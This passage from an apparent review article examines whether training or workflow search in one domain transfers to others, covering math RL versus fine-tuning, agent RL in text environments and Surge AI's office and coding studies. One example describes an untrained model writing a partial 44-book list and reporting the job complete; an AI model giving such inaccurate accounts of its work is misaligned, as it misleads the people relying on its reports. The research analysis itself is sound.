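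| Commonsense | 38.2 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 56.0 | **73.8** |
| All six mixed | 62.2 | 40.6 | 52.1 | 39.0 | 65.9 | 73.5 |

The workflow found by searching on science examples scored lowest of the six on science, and the one found on law examples scored highest on mathematics. Without commonsense, which has true-or-false questions, the remaining five workflows averaged 48.7% both in their own domains and in the others, so searching in the matching domain gave no advantage on average. Searching on a mixture of all six domains, with the same number of examples, gave an average of 55.6%, compared with 52.9% for the six specialized workflows in their own domains.

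This may mean that the workflows contain general techniques that carry over, or that they add so little that the model produces nearly the same result with any of them. A row for the model without a workflow would help show which explanation is right, but the table doesn't include one.

So and colleagues found signs of the second explanation in AgentDropout, a method that starts with a fully connected group of agents and removes links. When they gave science questions to a group tuned on law, its agents mostly abandoned their assigned roles. On a measure of how closely each agent's output matches its own role and differs from the other agents' output, the group scored only 22% of its level on law. Yet it answered 41.8% of the science questions correctly, compared with 38.9% for the group tuned on science. The underlying model seems to have solved many of these problems despite the design.

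Some transfers failed almost completely because the answers were in the wrong format. The AgentDropout group tuned on commonsense questions scored 0.6% on law and 0.1% on science because it kept answering "true" or "false" to questions that needed a different kind of answer. These scores are almost no evidence of how well the group can reason.

Sun and colleagues ran a test labeled cross-domain, but it used two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K. They built a collection of workflows, and a component that chooses among them, on one benchmark and applied them to the other. Workflows built on GSM8K kept nearly all the benefit on MATH, scoring 53.6%, compared with 53.9% for workflows built on MATH. Workflows built on MATH kept less than half the benefit on GSM8K, scoring 89.7%, compared with 93.2% for workflows built on GSM8K and 87.5% for direct prompting. The workflows built for harder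 problems therefore lacked some of what helps with easier ones.

### Learning in one science, working in another

Some agents revise their own memory, prompts or code as they work, without changing the model's weights. In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether four such agents could learn from tasks in one science and improve in others. Each agent practiced on nine or ten modeling tasks from one science. The researchers then froze it and tested it on 20 new tasks, five from each of four sciences.

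The score for a task is

e_ref / (e_ref + e)

where e is the distance between the agent's result and the best possible one, and e_ref is the same distance for a reference solution. If the reference misses by 10 units and the agent by 8, the agent scores 10/18 = 0.56. Matching the reference gives 0.5. These are the percentage changes in the score over all 20 tasks:

| System | Practiced on physics | Life sciences | Earth and space | Chemistry |
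|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | +0.39 | +1.44 | +0.75 | +2.24 |
| SIA-H | −0.46 | −0.68 | −0.77 | −1.65 |
| HyperAgents | +1.68 | −2.48 | −0.30 | −1.61 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | +1.15 | +2.62 | −0.37 | +1.18 |

Practice always raised EvoScientist's score and always lowered SIA-H's, but the changes are tiny. The standard error of EvoScientist's starting score alone is about 1.1% of that score. Across the four systems, practice raised scores by an average of about 0.6% in the science practiced and 0.1% in the others. This is weak evidence of transfer and only slightly stronger evidence of learning within a science.

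EvoScientist improved in physics by 2.2% to 7.3% after practicing on any of the four sciences. All four comparisons use the same starting score, so if that score was low by chance, practice could appear to transfer broadly when it doesn't.

Individual runs are more informative because they show which lessons carried over. EvoScientist had learned in chemistry to make its own checks resemble the final test. Two physics tasks required predictions beyond the observed range, so five of its six runs checked their models by predicting beyond the range they were fitted to. On one of these tasks, about the strength of layered materials, all three runs beat every run from before the practice. HyperAgents had learned in physics that simple, smooth models work best on small data sets. When estimating chlorophyll in leaves from images, it mixed a simple linear model into better ones, and all three runs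 got worse.

Xu and colleagues also had the systems practice on short data-analysis tasks before testing them on the same 20 modeling tasks. EvoScientist learned to write a separate program to verify its numbers, which it did in 38 of 60 test runs, up from 2 of 60. In one run, this exposed a bug that had made its predictions constant. Verification is useful on many kinds of task, but it improves the score only when careless mistakes are limiting it. On another task, the code was correct but the chosen model was poor, so verification did not help. Overall, EvoScientist gained 1.13% and HyperAgents 0.55%, while InternAgent-1.5 lost 0.13% and SIA-H lost 2.74%.

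### Reusing abilities within a domain

In *EvoAgentBench*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate lessons of this kind. They extracted "abilities" from records of earlier runs. Each ability consists of a procedure, when to use it and the limits of its use. HyperAgents' preference for simple models lacked such limits. The benchmark covers web research, algorithms, software repair and professional work, using tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench Verified and GDPval.

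Despite this range, EvoAgentBench tests transfer within domains. Within each domain, it links tasks that share an ability and includes a related training task for every test task. An agent might reuse a debugging procedure on a new software fault, but none of the results isolates the effect of applying that procedure to web research.

Within domains, good instructions helped consistently. When the researchers supplied abilities that they had curated and matched to each test task, scores rose in all 24 combinations of domain, scaffold and model. The average gain for each of the three models was between 5.8 and 10.5 points. The abilities came from runs by other models, so they were not specific to one model. This is a best case, because the matching used labels that an agent would not have in practice.

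The three automatic methods, which had to extract and choose their own lessons, each lowered the score in at least one combination. Memento, which retrieves the most similar past task, caused the largest drop, cutting the share of solved tasks from 45.8% to 9.5% in one software setting. With the same model in the other scaffold, it gained 2.9 points.

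## Training experiments on transfer between domains

The most direct way to test whether improving a model's mathematics also improves its programming is to train a copy on mathematics alone, then give both versions the same programming tests. The versions differ only in that training, so if their scores differ by more than chance, the training caused the difference. Correlations between scores across companies' models can't show that training in one domain improves performance in another.

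Training on mathematics problems may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks just by teaching it to put its answers in the required form, without improving its reasoning. Training is expensive, so researchers often do a single run and cannot tell how much the result would vary if they repeated it.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. This base model had learned to continue text but had not been trained as an assistant. For supervised fine-tuning, the larger model Qwen3-32B wrote solutions, and the smaller model learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. For reinforcement learning, the smaller model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the training made the correct ones more likely.

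| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH (500 problems) | competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming contests | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | questions about planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
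| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | conversation about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval | spotting made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning raised the scores in mathematics and graduate science by similar amounts. Reinforcement learning also raised the programming score by 11 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 8. The fine-tuned model got much worse on the last three benchmarks, which need little reasoning.

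Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model wrote on every task, including those where long reasoning didn't help. When asked to write a resignation email, the fine-tuned model inserted words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Huan and colleagues counted 158 tokens in its response that the original model would have ranked differently, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model's score of 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgments, is far below chance, probably because it rarely gave an answer the grader could read rather than because it could no longer recognize false statements.

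### The transferability index

To compare models, Huan and colleagues divide the improvement elsewhere by the improvement in mathematics. The relative gain on one benchmark is

(new score − old score) / old score

and the transferability index for a group of benchmarks is

100 × (average relative gain in the group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means that scores in the group rose, in relative terms, half as much as scores in mathematics. A negative index means that the group's scores fell while mathematics scores rose.

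For the model trained by reinforcement learning, the relative gains on the four benchmarks that need little reasoning were 182% on CoQA, 14.0% on HaluEval, 9.3% on MC-TACO (common sense about time) and 1.2% on IFEval. They average 51.6%. The four mathematics benchmarks gained 328.5%, 308.6%, 45.4% and 21.1%, an average of 175.9%. The index is therefore

100 × 51.6 / 175.9 = 29.3

Nearly all of this comes from CoQA, where the starting score was only 10%. Without CoQA the index would be 4.6. Relative gains tend to be large when the starting score is low. A base model may score 10% on a reading test because it keeps writing after it has answered.

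The index can also be high for a model that improved little in mathematics, so the raw scores are a better guide to what changed. One version, fine-tuned to imitate solutions written without extended reasoning, gained only 4.6 points on average in mathematics, and its programming score fell. Its index for other reasoning tasks was still 741.5, because the calculation divides a very large relative gain on ACPBench by a small one in mathematics.

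The index differs consistently between training methods. In a wider comparison of 15 models, most of them published by other groups, all nine fine-tuned models had a negative index on tests that need little reasoning, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one. These models also differ in their data and starting points, so the controlled experiment is better evidence that the training method matters.

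### The same problems, two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, applied reinforcement learning with the same collection of mathematics problems to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. These are some of the changes, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
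| LiveCodeBench | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| CodeContests (programming contests) | +2.6 | −3.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| ToolUse (choosing and calling tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| MC-TACO | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| IFEval | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| CoQA | +41.8 | +26.3 |

After mathematics training, Qwen's and Gemma's scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Qwen improved at graduate science and planning but got worse at tool use, while Gemma showed the reverse pattern, so a developer who tested only one model would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

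The comparison between Gemma and Qwen is imperfect because Gemma learned very little mathematics. It gained less than one problem in 30 on AIME 2024, so it had little improvement to transfer. Gemma, unlike Qwen, had also already been trained as an assistant, which could explain the gap between them as much as any difference between the two model families.

The Qwen half of the experiment nearly repeats the earlier one, with the same starting model and almost the same problems, but it did not reproduce all the results. Huan and colleagues found small gains on IFEval and HaluEval after reinforcement learning, whereas Cheng and colleagues found losses of nearly 7 points on both. The untrained model also scored 54.3% on ACPBench in the newer tests, compared with 10.7% in the older ones. Most of the older study's 55-point gain on ACPBench must therefore come from how the researchers prompted or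 graded the untrained model, and about 12 points is a more believable estimate of transfer.

The gain on GPQA Diamond reappeared at about a third of its earlier size, and the gain on LiveCodeBench at about half. This is fairly good evidence that, for this one model, reinforcement learning on mathematics somewhat improves science and programming answers.

Another run suggests transfer in the other direction, from programming to mathematics. Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's mathematics set and trained for the same number of steps. Programming scores rose, as expected, but so did all four mathematics scores, including AIME 2024, which went from 33.1% to 46.2%. The programming problems may have helped, since this run included slightly less mathematics training. With only one run of each kind, random variation in training could also explain some of the difference.

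### Shifting preferences among strategies

Cheng and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mainly changes which methods a model tries. They collected 16 responses from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after mathematics training, and used a language model to group the responses by solution strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after.

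In one programming question, the task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given distance apart in a list. Before training, eight of the model's 16 responses used binary search on a sorted list, six compared pairs of numbers directly and two used another approach. After training on mathematics, all 16 used binary search. But across questions, about 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may have been new, or just rare before training.

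In the mathematical version of this account, a model first picks a strategy z for a prompt x and then writes an answer y:

probability of (z, y) = probability of z given x × probability of y given x and z

Training on one problem changes the odds between strategies there, and the change spreads to other prompts according to a number c, which measures how similar the prompts are in the model's internal representation. In the simplest case, with one training problem and two strategies,

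new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^c

Suppose a model derives a formula in 40% of its attempts at a training problem and checks every case in the other 60%. Only the formula works, and training raises its share to 80%, which increases the odds of choosing it sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. On a new task where the model used to choose each strategy half the time, it now derives a formula in 86% of attempts if c = 1 (odds of 6:1), 71% if c = 0.5, and still 50% if c = 0.

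If the new task also needs a formula, and the model always succeeds when it chooses the right strategy, its success rate rises from 50% to 86%. If the task instead requires checking every case, the rate falls from 50% to 14%. Similarity between tasks therefore determines how strongly the training affects performance on the new task, while the direction of the effect depends on whether the strategies that the training favored work there.

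On this account, supervised fine-tuning is riskier because it strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that produces correct answers, roughly preserving their relative probabilities. The demonstrations in this experiment came from a larger Qwen model, which would explain why they suited Qwen better than Gemma. After fine-tuning, Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. But the fine-tuned Qwen scored 56.1% on GPQA Diamond, higher than both versions trained by reinforcement learning.

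The account explains how both results could occur, but the evidence for it is limited. The strategy counts cover only Qwen, on six benchmarks where its scores rose, so they can't show that Gemma lost points because it had abandoned strategies it needed. The mathematics also assumes that the model's internal representation of a prompt stays fixed during training. To predict transfer, researchers would have to know which strategies a new task needs and how similar its prompts are to the training problems, and neither is easy to measure.

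Results from repeated attempts give some further support to the idea that training concentrates attempts on favored strategies and drops a few rare ones that had occasionally worked. On AIME 2024, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 16% to 33% after mathematics training, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25. The pattern did not hold on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the original model solved in only 4% of attempts, where the share of problems solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

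### Agents trained in one environment

All of these tests need only one response per question. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act over many steps in four text environments: an online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle on a grid (Sokoban), household tasks (ALFWorld) and a simulated laboratory (SciWorld). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in all four.

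In preliminary runs, scores in the other environments had fallen as training went on, so the researchers looked for ways to limit the damage. The main results show why. Each row below is a training environment, each column is a test, and bold marks the environment in which the model trained:

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
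| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Every score outside the training environment fell, by 2 to 8 points. These figures are averages over three training runs, so one bad run is unlikely to explain the drops.

Training in ALFWorld lowered scores in other environments by an average of 6.7 points, while training in SciWorld lowered them by only 2.2. Liu and colleagues link this difference to how much information the agent has to read at each step and how long its plans have to be. ALFWorld's descriptions average about 1,600 characters, roughly half the length of those in the other three environments. WebShop's descriptions are long, but its tasks take the fewest steps. Sokoban and SciWorld combine long descriptions with long plans, and training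 in them lowered other scores the least. Realism had no obvious effect, since training in Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, lowered other scores less than training in ALFWorld, a simulated household.

With only four environments, many other differences between them could produce the same ranking. The measure of planning is especially weak because the averages for ALFWorld and Sokoban are 42 and 44 steps, and failed runs count as 50 steps no matter how many steps the plan required.

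The evidence about information is better because the researchers directly changed how much of it the agent saw. In about half of the training runs, they added irrelevant text, such as a screen in a household room that displayed a shopping page. This raised the combined score in the other environments in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33% according to the published success rates. The paper gives higher percentages for three of the six, but its own scores don't support them. Reinforcement learning in WebShop lowered the model's total score in the other three environments from 54.0 to 39.8 without the added text, but only to 53.1 with it.

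These experiments measure forgetting more than transfer to something new. Llama could barely do the SciWorld tasks at first, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop before the reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning protected those three skills. For example, training on Sokoban cut the WebShop score by 11% with the fine-tuning and by 56% without it. But the examples did not include Sokoban, and the fine-tuning made Llama's Sokoban skill easier to lose. Training on WebShop cut the Sokoban score by 36% with the fine-tuning and barely changed it without.

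### From office work to software repair

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks with spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsers and command lines. None involved software engineering. A typical successful run took 30 to 40 turns of tool use, and the grader checked the final state of the files against a list of criteria.

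The model first learned to imitate 3,000 high-scoring runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then practiced on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. These are the scores on benchmarks that played no part in the training:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
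| SWE-Bench Pro | repairing software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | command-line jobs | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The gain on Toolathlon is the least surprising, since the training tasks used some of the same tools. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses hidden tests to check whether a code change works, is the best evidence of transfer. It is 5.8 points, or about 42 of 731 tasks. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 2.2 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in which tasks were chosen. On Terminal-Bench 2, which checks the state of a computer after the agent finishes, the gain is only two or three of 89 tasks and could easily be due to chance.

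Mehta and colleagues then compared how the model worked before and after training. On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model ran a formal test in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%. It reread the same information less often, and its average patch shrank from 416 added lines to 112. They found similar changes in office work. On one task about a library catalog, the original model wrote a partial list of 44 books, read the file back and reported that the job was complete. The trained model compared two views of the source workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 authors before it continued.

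Checking a result against an independent source is useful in both domains, which makes this a plausible explanation of the gain, but not the only one. Runs that met less than half of the criteria received a minimum reward of up to 0.40 for making tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally. A run that met 20% of the criteria could therefore earn 0.40 instead of 0.20, so the model may partly have learned to keep trying. It may also have picked up habits from Kimi K2.6 that have little to do with office work. The researchers did not test the two training stages separately or train without the minimum reward, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

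Results on the 363 training tasks stopped improving in a second pass and got worse in a third, which suggests that the model had begun to learn the tasks themselves.

### Training on code

In an October 2026 study, Mehta and colleagues used only reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, the model that forgot requirements in the programming benchmarks discussed earlier, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, so passing 3 of 12 gave a reward of 0.25, but breaking any existing behavior reduced the reward to zero.

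| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (building whole systems) | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The six benchmarks amount to five independent tests, because version 4 of Terminal-Bench is a repaired version 3. Two of the gains came in scaffolds the model had not used in training, so it had learned more than how to operate one scaffold. The median DeepSWE run also shortened from 150 steps to 98.

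All of this is transfer within coding. The training tasks resemble SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench in format, and Mehta and colleagues tested no mathematics, science questions or web research. Some Terminal-Bench tasks do involve other subjects. On one physics simulation, the original model wrote a program that wrongly treated the problem as one-dimensional, then tested it against data built on the same assumption. The trained model picked a two-dimensional solution in advance, worked out the input that should produce it and used the pair as a check. The training set contained no tasks of this kind. However, the researchers chose such examples from tasks that the model had newly solved, so the examples don't show how often it checked its work this way or how often doing so failed to help.

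The office study and the coding study both come from Surge AI, which sells the kind of training data used in them and so has a commercial interest in finding that a small set of expert-written tasks teaches general skills. Other organizations wrote the external benchmarks, which limits how much that interest could have influenced the scores. A bigger weakness is that each study used only one training run. The coding study's statistical test accounts for chance variation in the benchmark tasks, but not for variation between training runs on the same data.

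The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, claims that reinforcement learning on about 120,000 coding environments also improved the company's model on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. Such transfer would justify treating a gain in programming as a sign of gains elsewhere. But the evidence is a chart of scores during training, and the text does not state how large the gains were or compare them with the effect of training directly on the other domains.

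Xiaomi's training method suggests that the transfer was not enough. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. To avoid it, the company trained specialist models for areas such as mathematics, search and coding, then trained a single model to learn from all of them. The deep explanation of the general factor is that a single ability drives all the others, while the contingent explanation is that each ability needs its own work. Xiaomi's method fits the contingent explanation better, but it doesn't rule out partial transfer.

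### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the starting model. Qwen3-14B-Base had not been trained as an assistant, so almost any reinforcement learning could improve how it answered questions and raise its scores on several benchmarks. Gemma and Llama had already had this training, so further training could more easily lower their scores. But prior training as an assistant can't be the whole explanation. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) used Qwen2.5 models, including one already trained to follow instructions, and found that training in one environment usually improved performance in others, though it sometimes reduced it. Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite with Llama.

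Transfer also depends on how close the tasks are, but surface similarity is a poor measure of that closeness. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which covers six social environments, transfer was largest between the two that involve negotiating a price. Training in one raised the score in the other from 0.174 to 0.491, and training in the other direction raised the first one's score from 0.318 to 0.502. SciWorld resembles a harder ALFWorld, with experiments instead of chores, yet training Llama in ALFWorld hurt its SciWorld score more than training in the shop or the box puzzle did.

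The goal of the training can matter as much as the setting. *State2State* (2026) compares two ways of training a model in ScienceWorld (the same laboratory as SciWorld) before testing it in ALFWorld. Training on tasks people had written for the laboratory transferred little, while training to reach situations found by exploring it transferred better with the same number of training steps. A model may learn more about how actions change an environment by pursuing many different goals there.

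*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a related result for a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Training on command-line data alone raised the model's prediction scores by 14.2 points on the command line, 11.5 on software projects and 11.8 on web search. These domains have different commands and formats, but in all of them an error at one step affects what happens later. Because the scores measure prediction rather than task completion, the gains don't show that an agent built on this model would search the web or repair software better.

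The distinction between knowledge and working habits helps reconcile the office study with the losses in the four text environments. Learning where household objects tend to be doesn't help in an online shop, and training hard on it may displace something else. But rereading the instructions or checking a file against its source is useful on almost any long job. If Mehta and colleagues are right about what their model learned, these habits should help most where agents fail through carelessness and least where they lack specialist knowledge. Such training would then do little for the bioinformatics tasks described earlier, and even less for a GPQA question answered without tools, where the model has no file to inspect or program to run.

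No experiment with published figures has tested that prediction across the usual mix of benchmarks. Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics but did not test long agent tasks such as GAIA or SWE-bench. The two Surge AI studies trained agents but did not report scores on AIME or GPQA. A stronger experiment would train several starting models on each domain in turn, repeat every run and test each trained model on all the domains. It would also leave enough room for answers in any format the grader can read.
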